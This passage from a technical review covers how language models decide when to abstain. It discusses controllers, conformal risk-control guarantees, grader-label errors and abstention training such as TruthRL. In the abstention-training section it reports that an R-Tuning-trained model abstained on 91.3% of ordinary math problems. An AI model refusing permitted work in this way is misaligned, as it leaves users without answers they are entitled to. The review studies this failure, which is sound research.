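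A developer would also have to choose the best class of controller without seeing the test results. Jiang and colleagues simulated this by using cross-validation on the training portion to select the controller. On FOLIO, the gain over always answering fell from 0.033 to 0.003. The procedure selected a router in 19 of 25 runs, a per-input controller in four and a fixed action in two. Jiang and colleagues suggest ruling out per-input controllers when the dataset is smaller than the formula requires, but they don't report a test of that rule.

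The ranking of the two controller classes was not stable on the two image benchmarks. On A-OKVQA, the decision-tree router had a loss of 0.374, lower than that of the per-input controller in the table. On HallusionBench, the router overtook the per-input controller in two of seven variations of the loss weights. Both classes beat the fixed action on both benchmarks, so the evidence for using some controller is stronger than for choosing a particular class.

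On TextVQA, the loss is 1 minus an accuracy score that gives partial credit. One action predicted the answer from the question and the objects in the image, and the other copied text that character-recognition software had found in the image. The prior-gated controller copied the text when the software's confidence was high and otherwise used a learned fallback. Its loss was 0.8212, lower than any simpler class. But only this controller had access to the software's confidence, so the result mainly shows the value of that information. A per-input controller with the same information might have done as well.

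### The tail-margin assumption

The sample-size theorem assumes that the error rate among the low-scoring inputs exceeds break-even by at least β. Since β = α − α₀, this error rate must be at least as high as the AUC. However, AUC describes the ranking of all the answers and, unlike the error rate in the lowest-scoring 30%, doesn't depend on how many are wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AUC is only a stand-in here, and use it to compute the required sample sizes.

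The assumption fails on A-OKVQA. The model answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, so 16.9% of its answers were wrong. Even if the score placed every wrong answer in the lowest 30%, the error rate in that group would be 0.169/0.3 = 0.56, which is below the break-even rate of 0.874 − 0.246 = 0.628. Abstaining on the lowest 30% would therefore increase the loss, no matter how many examples the developer had. The formula nevertheless gives a requirement of 45 examples, and the benchmark has 1,145.

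Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of cap to show that a per-input controller cannot help on SMS-Spam, but they do not apply it to A-OKVQA. A smaller group could still work, since a perfect score would break even at q = 0.27. The controllers in the experiment could also choose among four actions and use any q, so the measured improvement on A-OKVQA is real, but the theorem does not explain it.

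HallusionBench is less of a problem. The assumption would require the lowest-scoring 30% of answers to contain about 65% of all errors, which is hard to achieve with a score whose AUC is 0.72. But even if the true margin were 0.10 instead of the estimated 0.469, the formula would require only about 490 examples, and the benchmark has 920.

A developer can avoid the assumption by measuring the low-scoring group's error rate directly on labelled examples and comparing it with the break-even rate α₀. If 75 of 100 answers in the group are wrong and α₀ is 0.633, the error rate exceeds α₀ by about 0.12, whatever the AUC.

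## Guarantees on the error rate of released answers

An error rate measured on a calibration set is only an estimate. If 10 of the 200 answers above a threshold are wrong, the true error rate there could plausibly be 3% or 8%. Developers who try many thresholds and keep the lowest one that looks safe also tend to pick one at which the calibration set was lucky. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that leave a margin for this luck. The developer names a limit α and grades a set of answers, and the method returns a threshold with a proof that the limit holds for new questions. (In the sample-size formula for per-input controllers, α stood for AUC. Here it is always the target error rate.)

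The guarantees hold for any language model and any score. If the score is useless, the system withholds almost every answer, but the limit still holds. The calibration questions and the new question must be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Questions drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. A threshold calibrated on exam questions carries no guarantee for help-desk questions, because the two kinds are not exchangeable.

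### Limiting how often a wrong answer is released

In the first section's example, 6% of all questions ended in a released wrong answer, while 10% of the released answers were wrong. Controlling these rates requires different methods. The first is easier to control because raising the threshold can withhold wrong answers without releasing new ones, so the rate cannot increase.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for any bounded loss with this property. For released wrong answers it works as follows:

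1. The frozen model answers n calibration questions, the controller scores the answers, and a grader marks each one right or wrong.
2. For each threshold λ, the developer counts W(λ), the number of wrong answers that λ would release.
3. The controller uses the lowest λ for which (W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the new question as if its answer were wrong and released. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives an example with 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5%. The threshold can release at most 18 wrong calibration answers, since (18 + 1)/301 is 6.3% and (19 + 1)/301 is 6.6%.

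To see why this works, suppose we had already graded the new question. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which wrong releases make up at most α of all 301 questions. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the 301, so its chance of a wrong release at λ′ is the fraction of wrong releases among them, which is at most α. The actual method counts the new question as a wrong release, so its threshold is at least as high as λ′ and its risk is also at most α.

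*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a frozen Gemini Pro. The model gave one answer at zero temperature and ten more with random sampling, then judged how many of the ten matched the first. The controller abstained if too few matched. It kept wrong releases within the limit on two question sets. It abstained less than a controller that used the answer's log-probability on the set with longer answers, and about equally often on the set with short trivia answers.

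*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new questions. A developer has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one can lead to a threshold whose risk is above α. On its own, a 5% limit on the average risk implies only that the true risk reaches 50% for at most one calibration set in ten, by Markov's inequality.

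Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested methods whose risk limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. These methods need a wider margin. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, a simple version adds 3.4 percentage points to the observed risk, while the guarantee that holds on average adds about 0.1.

### Limiting the error rate among released answers

Users see only the released answers, so they usually care about selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Selective risk can rise when the threshold rises. If ten released answers include one error and a higher threshold withholds five of the correct ones, selective risk goes from 10% to 20%. The proof above fails in such cases, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true risk can then exceed the limit by almost any amount.

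Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a scan instead:

1. The controller scores the calibration answers and a grader marks them.
2. The developer fixes a list of thresholds without looking at the grades. Kotte takes 200 evenly spaced values and drops those that would release fewer than 20 answers.
3. Starting from the highest threshold, the developer computes an upper bound U on the true error rate of the released answers.
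4. If U ≤ α, the threshold is certified and the scan moves to the next lower one. At the first failure it stops, and the controller uses the lowest certified threshold. If the highest threshold fails, there is no certificate.

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean:

U = R̂ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

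where R̂ is the observed error rate and m is the number of released calibration answers. For δ = 0.1, ln(2/δ) is 3.00. Suppose the target is 10% and 5% of the released answers are wrong:

m = 200: U = 0.05 + √(3.00/400) = 0.137

m = 1,000: U = 0.05 + √(3.00/2,000) = 0.089

The threshold fails with 200 released answers and passes with 1,000. At this observed error rate, it needs about 600.

Each test has up to a 10% chance (δ) of wrongly passing a bad threshold. Because the scan stops at the first failure, its chance of certifying any bad threshold is also at most 10%, even over 200 thresholds. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) sketches the proof. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if the first one in the list with a true error rate above α passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

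*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, by Dong and Shinnou (2026), describes CIC, a method with the same goal. Their theorem covers a scan that does not stop, with each of K thresholds tested at δ/K to correct for this. Their Hoeffding margin uses ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), which would give a bound of 8.4% for the 1,000 answers above. Correcting for K = 200 thresholds raises the bound to 11.2%, and the same threshold fails.

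### The choice of bound

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of losses, so its bound is looser than necessary when errors are rare. Kotte compares it with two alternatives. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance, which is small if nearly all answers are right. The betting method starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each released calibration answer, bets that the error rate is below α. If the true error rate is α or higher, these bets cannot make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. Reaching 10 units therefore certifies the threshold at δ = 0.1.

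Dong and Shinnou use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which follows from the exact distribution of the number of errors but applies only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. The formulas give the following minimum sample sizes for certifying one threshold at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.1 when all released calibration answers are correct.

| Bound | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, with ln(2/δ) | 150 |
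| Empirical Bernstein | 71 |
| Betting | 49 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 22 |

For the 200 answers with 10 errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 7.6%, so the threshold that fails with Hoeffding's bound would pass easily on the same data.

A developer should also start the scan at a threshold that releases enough answers to make certification possible. If Kotte's highest threshold releases only 20 answers, none of the three bounds in that study can certify it at a 10% target, even with no errors, and the scan ends before it reaches thresholds with enough data. *Learn then Test* (2021) allows several starting points, with δ divided among them.

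A newer alternative accepts an average guarantee for selective risk. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses the obvious rule of taking the lowest threshold at which the observed selective risk is at most α. The price is an allowance for instability:

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one example is left out. With α = 0.10, n = 1,000 and an average K of 5, β is 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos subtracts β directly from the guaranteed accuracy. However, β limits an average over all questions, so the allowance for released answers should be β divided by coverage, or 1.8 points if the system answers half the questions. K is also unknown. Angelopoulos suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration data, which makes the guarantee approximate. For bounded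 losses in general, the excess shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), and disappears if the loss can only fall.

### Averages over users and questions

A small δ protects against an unlucky calibration set, but the guaranteed error rate is still an average over questions. Suppose 80% of the released answers concern common topics, with an error rate of 2.5%, and 20% concern rare ones, with an error rate of 40%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%, which satisfies a 10% guarantee, even though a user who asks only about rare topics would find 40% of the released answers wrong.

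The proofs assume that the new question is drawn at random, so the guarantees don't apply to a particular question once someone has seen it. A developer can calibrate separately for each group of users or topics, but then each group needs its own graded answers. With an observed error rate of 5% and a target of 10%, Hoeffding's bound requires about 600 graded, released answers per group.

### The abstention floor

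Some targets are out of reach unless the system withholds many answers. Let μ be the error rate if the system releases everything, and Φ its coverage. Released wrong answers make up at most αΦ of all questions if the target is met. Withheld wrong answers make up at most 1 − Φ, which is the case where every withheld answer is wrong. Together they account for all the errors:

μ ≤ αΦ + (1 − Φ)

Solving for the abstention rate gives

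1 − Φ ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

For μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the floor is 0.14/0.90 = 15.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 are wrong. Withholding 156 of the wrong ones leaves 84 errors among 844 released answers, just under 10%. Withholding fewer would miss the target even with a perfect score. These values are from Kotte's test of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on finding names in news articles. For the 3-billion-parameter version, μ was 0.42 and the floor was 35.6%.

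A limit on wrong releases as a share of all questions is slightly easier to meet. It requires withholding at least μ − α of the answers, which is 14% in the example.

The floor follows from arithmetic, so more calibration data or a tighter bound cannot lower it. A controller that only releases or withholds answers cannot lower it either, because freezing the model fixes μ for a given source of questions. Kotte recommends estimating μ before anything else. A low floor doesn't mean a target can be met. For Qwen2.5-3B on Shen's science questions, the floor is only 6%, but no threshold reliably met a 20% target.

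### How many configurations can be certified

Kotte ran the scan on six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The eight datasets involved finding names in text, answering factual and multiple-choice questions, and extracting data into JSON. There were 716 configurations, with up to six scores for each model and dataset and four targets from 5% to 20%. The table shows how many had a certified threshold at δ = 0.1.

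| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Losses with low variance, of 88 | Losses with high variance, of 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

None of these thresholds gave an error rate above its limit on the test data. Over five random splits, the betting method produced 409 certificates, one of which failed. The margins were evidently wide, since δ = 0.1 allows far more failures.

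Most certificates went to the configurations that least needed a guarantee. JSON extraction, with an average loss of only 3.3%, passed without any abstention. At a 10% target, the average floor was 36% for multiple-choice questions, 40% for finding names and 58% for factual questions.

The low totals are a poor estimate of how many tasks could be certified. Many configurations used weak scores. The probability margin between the top two tokens had an AUC of about 0.54 on the news articles, compared with 0.71 for agreement among repeated answers. Kotte's version of semantic entropy grouped answers only if they matched exactly, and was close to chance on most datasets. The two multiple-choice datasets had about 240 calibration questions each, and some scans may have failed at their first threshold because they had too few answers. But better scores may help less than hoped. Combining the scores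 with logistic regression raised AUC by 0.004 on average and never certified a configuration that no single score could.

The order of the bounds changed at looser targets. With a 30% target, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 configurations, the betting bound 41, and the Bernstein bound 35. The Bernstein bound includes the term 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)), or 7 percentage points for 100 answers, which outweighs its advantage when the losses vary a lot. Kotte notes that a bound related to Clopper–Pearson is never worse than Hoeffding's and would remove this reversal.

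Dong and Shinnou's results are more encouraging, partly because their models made fewer errors. They tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and multiple-choice commonsense questions. They used semantic entropy from ten samples as the score and randomly split the data into calibration and test halves 100 times. At a 5% target error rate on trivia, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while Clopper–Pearson yielded one in every split for four models. At 10%, both bounds always yielded a threshold, and coverage with Clopper–Pearson ranged from 52% to almost 100%.

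Qwen2.5-7B got 21.2% of the commonsense questions wrong. Meeting a 10% error target therefore requires withholding at least 12.4% of its answers. The system withheld 23.4% with the Clopper–Pearson bound and 28.0% with the Hoeffding bound. Slightly more than half of the abstention with Clopper–Pearson was unavoidable, and the rest came from imperfect ranking and the safety margin.

However, the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. The published algorithm uses the calibration scores as thresholds, tests each at δ instead of δ/K, and keeps the last one that passes even if earlier ones failed. Dong and Shinnou justify using the full δ by the kind of scan Kotte runs, but the proof for that scan requires stopping at the first failure. Their scan also starts at a threshold that releases only one answer. That threshold can never pass, so if the scan stopped at the first failure, it would never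 find a usable threshold. The results show that the method usually works on these datasets, but its limit isn't guaranteed.

Average error exceeded the target in two cases, both using Clopper–Pearson with a 5% target. Vicuna-13B averaged 5.5% on the commonsense questions, where only 14 of 100 splits produced a threshold, and Vicuna-7B had 5.7% on trivia in the only split that produced one. This can happen even with a valid method. The guarantee counts "no threshold found" as a success, so when thresholds are rare, most of them could exceed the target error without violating the guarantee. A developer who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one produces a threshold will end up with one of these rare thresholds.

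### One attempt under a token limit

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute when a model reasons at length, and a strict token limit often cuts the model off before it answers. Chen and Li propose Tail-CRC, which needs only one attempt. They first train the model with reinforcement learning to finish within the limit, then freeze it and calibrate a threshold with the average guarantee described above. The calibration treats each problem and its answer as one example, so the tokens within an answer can depend on one another in any way.

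The score averages the highest tenth of the surprises of the tokens after the reasoning ends, where a token's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability. In the earlier sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a year at 0.3, the two highest surprises average 0.61. This corresponds to a probability of 0.54, compared with a geometric mean of 0.93 over all the tokens, so the doubtful year affects the new score more than the plain average. In practice, the difference between the two scores was small. Across 36 combinations of model, task and token limit, each had the higher AUC in half. Both were much better than using only the tokens of the final boxed answer.

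The following results are for Qwen3-8B on test problems from Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming), with a 6.5% limit on wrong submissions and token limits of about 4,000 and 8,000.

| Test | Wrong submissions before calibration | After calibration | Errors among submitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 tokens | 30.3% | 5.8% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 tokens | 41.8% | 6.5% | 27% |
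| LiveCodeBench, 8,000 tokens | 11.8% | 4.8% | 8% |

The limit applies to the middle column. On Omni-MATH it held even though about one in four submitted answers was wrong, because the system submitted answers to fewer than a quarter of the problems. A reader who took "at most 6.5% errors" to describe the submitted answers would greatly underestimate how often they were wrong.

Chen and Li also tried to certify the error rate among submitted answers, at several targets for each of 18 combinations of model and token limit. They succeeded in 49 of 72 cases on mathematics problems from the same source as the training data, but in only 3 of 72 on Omni-MATH, all at a loose target of 30%. Certifying a 10% target requires at least 44 submitted calibration answers, even if all are correct, when δ = 0.1 is split across ten thresholds.

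The rate of wrong submissions stayed within the limit in 28 of 36 test settings. Misses are expected because the guarantee holds on average and a test set of 300 to 500 problems adds random variation. Repeating the calibration 2,000 times with different splits gave average rates of 6.3% and 6.4% in the two settings examined. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of average guarantee to how the model samples text.

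### Guarantees depend on the labels

Every method above assumes the grader's marks are correct. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the limit applies only to the errors the grader catches, and the real error rate can be much higher.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured this for text-to-SQL, where a model translates a question into a database query. The usual test runs the model's query and a reference query on the benchmark's database and marks the answer correct if the results match. But different queries can return the same table by coincidence. A query for all employees and a query for employees over 18 give identical results if every employee in the database is over 18.

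They sampled 50 queries for each of 508 questions from four models specialised in SQL. The confidence score was the share of queries in the largest group with identical results. They then calibrated a threshold to limit wrong releases to 10% of all questions. They graded the released answers with the benchmark's own database and with a suite of several hundred additional databases on which the released and reference queries must agree. Two SQL experts who didn't know the automatic grades also judged the released answers from two of the models.

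| Grader | Wrong releases, XiYanSQL-32B | Wrong releases, Kwai-AutoSQL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark database, also used for calibration | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Suite of databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The real risk, as judged by the experts, was about twice the promised 10% for one model and 1.7 times for the other. The experts left some questions undecided because of ambiguous wording, but the gap stayed between 6 and 12 percentage points however Liu and colleagues treated them.

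The stricter automatic test was not a safe substitute for the experts' judgment, because it understated their figure for one model and overstated it for the other. The experts found errors in 15% to 18% of the answers that the suite accepted, and judged that most of the answers it rejected were not wrong. Some reference queries were defective. One searched for a student as "timmothy ward", but the database capitalizes the name, so the query found nothing and the model's correct phone number was counted as an error. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference.

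The labels also affect which score looks best. In all 16 comparisons, an agreement score did better when the same databases were used to group the sampled queries and to grade them. For XiYanSQL-32B, grouping by the suite instead of the single database appeared to raise AUC by 0.083 when the suite was also used for grading. With the experts' grades, the gain was 0.015, and its confidence interval included zero.

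Free-text answers have the same problem. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, a test that two different dates or names might pass. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their grader by hand on 100 answers from the set with longer responses. A standard word-overlap score made 45 mistakes, so they switched to a language model as the judge and chose its cut-off so that it made 4. They calculated that the measured error rate was then at most 5 percentage points too low on average, so a certified error rate of 5% could be a true rate of 10%. A developer who wants such a correction has to check a random sample that includes answers the grader accepted, because the certificate misses the errors among them.

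## A separate controller compared with a model trained to abstain

A controller that only releases or withholds answers cannot correct the frozen model's errors, which set the abstention floor described in the previous section. Training can lower that floor by turning wrong answers into correct ones, and it can also teach the model to write "I don't know" without a controller. These better answers are the reason to choose abstention training, but a controller still lets an operator change how often the system answers.

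### What TruthRL changes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when p is above 0.5. The model writes several responses to each training question, and training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention therefore becomes more likely. If abstentions also received −1, training would not favor them over wrong answers.

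Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with the two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL gave more correct answers than the original model and fewer than half as many wrong ones. But training for correctness alone produced even more correct answers. A controller added to the model trained that way could match TruthRL's results by withholding answers to another 23.8% of the questions, if about 84% of those answers were wrong.

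Abstention training can also make a model abstain far too often on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG with a version of R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" on questions it failed in repeated attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before training.

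### Splitting the error rate in two

Wei and colleagues rank methods mainly by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model that is usually wrong can improve this score by abstaining at random. On MuSiQue, their hardest dataset, every method scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have come first.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal coverage. They count how many questions the trained model answers, set the controller's threshold so that it answers the same number, and compare the error rates. A system can then have fewer errors only if it writes fewer wrong answers or withholds more of them.

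Suppose the starting model gets W of N questions wrong. An abstention method is then applied, and the system answers a share c of the questions. Let

- F be the number of answered questions that go from wrong to correct
- B be the number that go from correct to wrong
- H be the number of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong

The system is left with W − F + B − H errors among cN answers. Dividing by cN gives the selective risk:

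r = W/(cN) − (F − B)/(cN) − H/(cN)

The system withholds (1 − c)N questions, so the share of them that the starting model got wrong is H/((1 − c)N). Zhang and colleagues call this share distinguishing ability, or rejection precision, and write it G_dis. They call (F − B)/(cN) answering ability, G_ans. With r₀ = W/N for the starting model's error rate,

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Two methods applied to the same model at the same coverage have the same r₀ and c, so any difference in their risk comes from G_ans or G_dis.

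For example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. Abstention training corrects 6 of the wrong answers, spoils 2 of the correct ones, and makes the model abstain on 30 questions, 26 of which it used to get wrong. It now makes 40 − 6 + 2 − 26 = 10 errors in 70 answers:

r = 0.40/0.70 − 4/70 − (30/70) × (26/30) = 0.571 − 0.057 − 0.371 = 0.143

A controller on the original model also withholds 30 answers, 26 of them wrong. It leaves 14 errors in 70 answers:

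r = 0.571 − 0 − 0.371 = 0.200

Both systems have a rejection precision of 87%. The trained model's risk is 5.7 percentage points lower only because it answers better.

The formula is exact, but it doesn't fully separate skill at answering from skill at choosing what to withhold. It counts corrected and spoiled answers only on questions the system answers, so a trained model that abstains wherever its new answers have become worse will have a higher G_ans.

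### Semantic entropy against TruthRL

Zhang and colleagues applied TruthRL to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each model separately on three sets of factual questions without documents. They then added controllers to the starting models. The table averages the nine combinations of model and question set. The value for random withholding equals the starting model's error rate, so it follows from their results, though their paper does not report it.

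| Method | Rejection precision | Answering gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random withholding | about 55% | 0 |
| Token probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL was far better than token probability at choosing what to withhold, but no better than semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers. Its average error rate was still lower than semantic entropy's (26.9% compared with 31.3%) because its answers were better, and this answering gain was positive in all nine combinations.

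Semantic entropy tied with TruthRL in rejection precision but needed ten extra answers per question, while TruthRL needs only a single response. A linear probe avoids the extra answers and had nearly the same error rate as semantic entropy, 31.5%, but it needs thousands of graded answers.

### Training for accuracy first

If TruthRL leads because its answers are better, a developer can train a model only to answer better and leave abstention to a controller. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They train the model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, freeze it, and then fit a controller to it.

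TAPS was compared with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO. *UCPO* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for expressing uncertainty as training proceeds, instead of fixing it in advance. Every method started from the same models and used the same training data. Coverage differs between the rows below, so the error rates are only comparable within a row.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Starting model with semantic entropy | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe |
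|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three versions | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS's average error rate was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's, 9.4 lower than UCPO's and 1.5 lower than TruthRL's. Even a controller on the unmodified model beat R-Tuning and UCPO, so retraining a model to abstain can be worse than adding a controller without retraining.

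TAPS's lead over TruthRL comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. With that model, TAPS had the lower error rate in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. With the other two models, it had the lower error rate in only 8 of 18 comparisons, and its average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The evidence therefore supports the view that TAPS performs as well as TruthRL and has adjustable coverage, but not that it is more accurate in general.

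Accuracy training can also make a controller's signals less reliable. It raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but on Llama-3.1-8B the token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model's hidden states. A developer who updates a model will therefore probably need to rebuild its controller.

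Grading errors are unlikely to explain the low error rates. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of the automatic grades by hand and found 25 correct answers marked as wrong or as abstentions, but only one error in the other direction.

### Whether a trained model's coverage can change

Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining gives little control over coverage. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered almost everything when this reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. From −0.9 to 0, its coverage was much lower and varied little. They also put a probe on top of the trained Qwen3-8B. The probe can lower coverage further, but it can't recover answers that the model never wrote.

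*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. If a model answers with probability s, the effect of the reward on its tendency to answer is proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at s = 0.001, so a model that has almost stopped answering learns almost nothing from the rewards it would earn by answering. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty's effect contains the same factor and fades too.

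They demonstrated this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mixture on which answering every question loses points. On 500 questions the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may avoid a complete collapse because its penalty is mild and its training questions may be easier.

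Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training, reward it for correct answers and accurate confidence, and apply a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. This moves the decision to abstain back outside the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar design in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* after trying to train Qwen3-4B to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. The model abstained about equally often whatever the stated threshold. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes another option, which is to train a model to begin its reply with a special token for refusing or responding. An operator can then set a threshold on the probability of the refusal token.

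However, a trained model can learn to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier failure partly to the common training step of dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. In a group with two abstentions and two wrong answers, a threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so the rewards differ from the group's average by +0.5 for abstentions and −0.5 for wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 and the differences are +4.5 and −4.5. After the division they are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that the higher threshold calls for more caution.

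He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Abstention training therefore leads to fixed coverage only with particular training methods.

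The model doesn't reliably reach the requested accuracy. At the 90% setting it fell 9 points short on average, and on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, it missed its targets by 38 points on average. He et al. also thresholded the confidence reported by a 30-billion-parameter model trained to report it. Its trade-off between risk and coverage was about as good as that of their own method at the same size. They didn't test a controller on a frozen model, so their experiments don't show whether a separate controller or a trained model is better.

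### Twelve training runs and a learned selector

Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B with short factual questions from TriviaQA. To build the controller, they had the frozen model write four candidate answers to each of 2,000 training questions. They then trained a separate set of LoRA weights on the same model to classify each of the 8,000 candidates as correct or incorrect. This selector takes only the question and the candidate as input and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". They calibrated its scores on 500 further questions, and the selector releases an answer if the calibrated score exceeds the threshold τ.

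The twelve reinforcement-learning runs changed the answering model instead. They cover four training recipes, each with three random seeds:

- Recipe A compares responses in groups of four and trains each question at one threshold.
- Recipe B uses groups of eight.
- Recipe C uses groups of eight and trains each question at three thresholds.
- Recipe D is the same as C except that the reward always uses a threshold of 0.75, whatever the prompt states.

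Terven and colleagues tested everything at τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85, two values not used in training. The score is the average from the first section, and it is above 0 only if the system does better than always abstaining. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, used only for testing.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Risk | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
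| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Recipe A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| Recipe B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| Recipe C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Recipe D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
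| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Compared with calibrated P(True), the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Its score was higher by 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), and it was higher with all three seeds. The selector also ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.852 compared with 0.779. The extra labels alone don't explain the higher score, since refitting the P(True) curve on the same 8,000 graded answers changed almost nothing.

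The average combines two different improvements. At τ = 0.65 both controllers answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for calibrated P(True). Since coverage was nearly equal and both controllers judged the same answers, the whole difference comes from better selection. At τ = 0.85 calibrated P(True) released only two answers, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions with a risk of 11.3%.

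The reinforcement-learning results are inconclusive, because none of the differences between recipes was statistically reliable and their direction changed between seeds. Making the reward follow the stated threshold, which is the difference between C and D, improved the score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lowered it by 0.019 with the third. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about 2 points under either recipe. One obstacle, which Terven and colleagues point out, is that if all the responses in a group are answers, a higher τ lowers every reward equally, and subtracting the group's average removes the effect.

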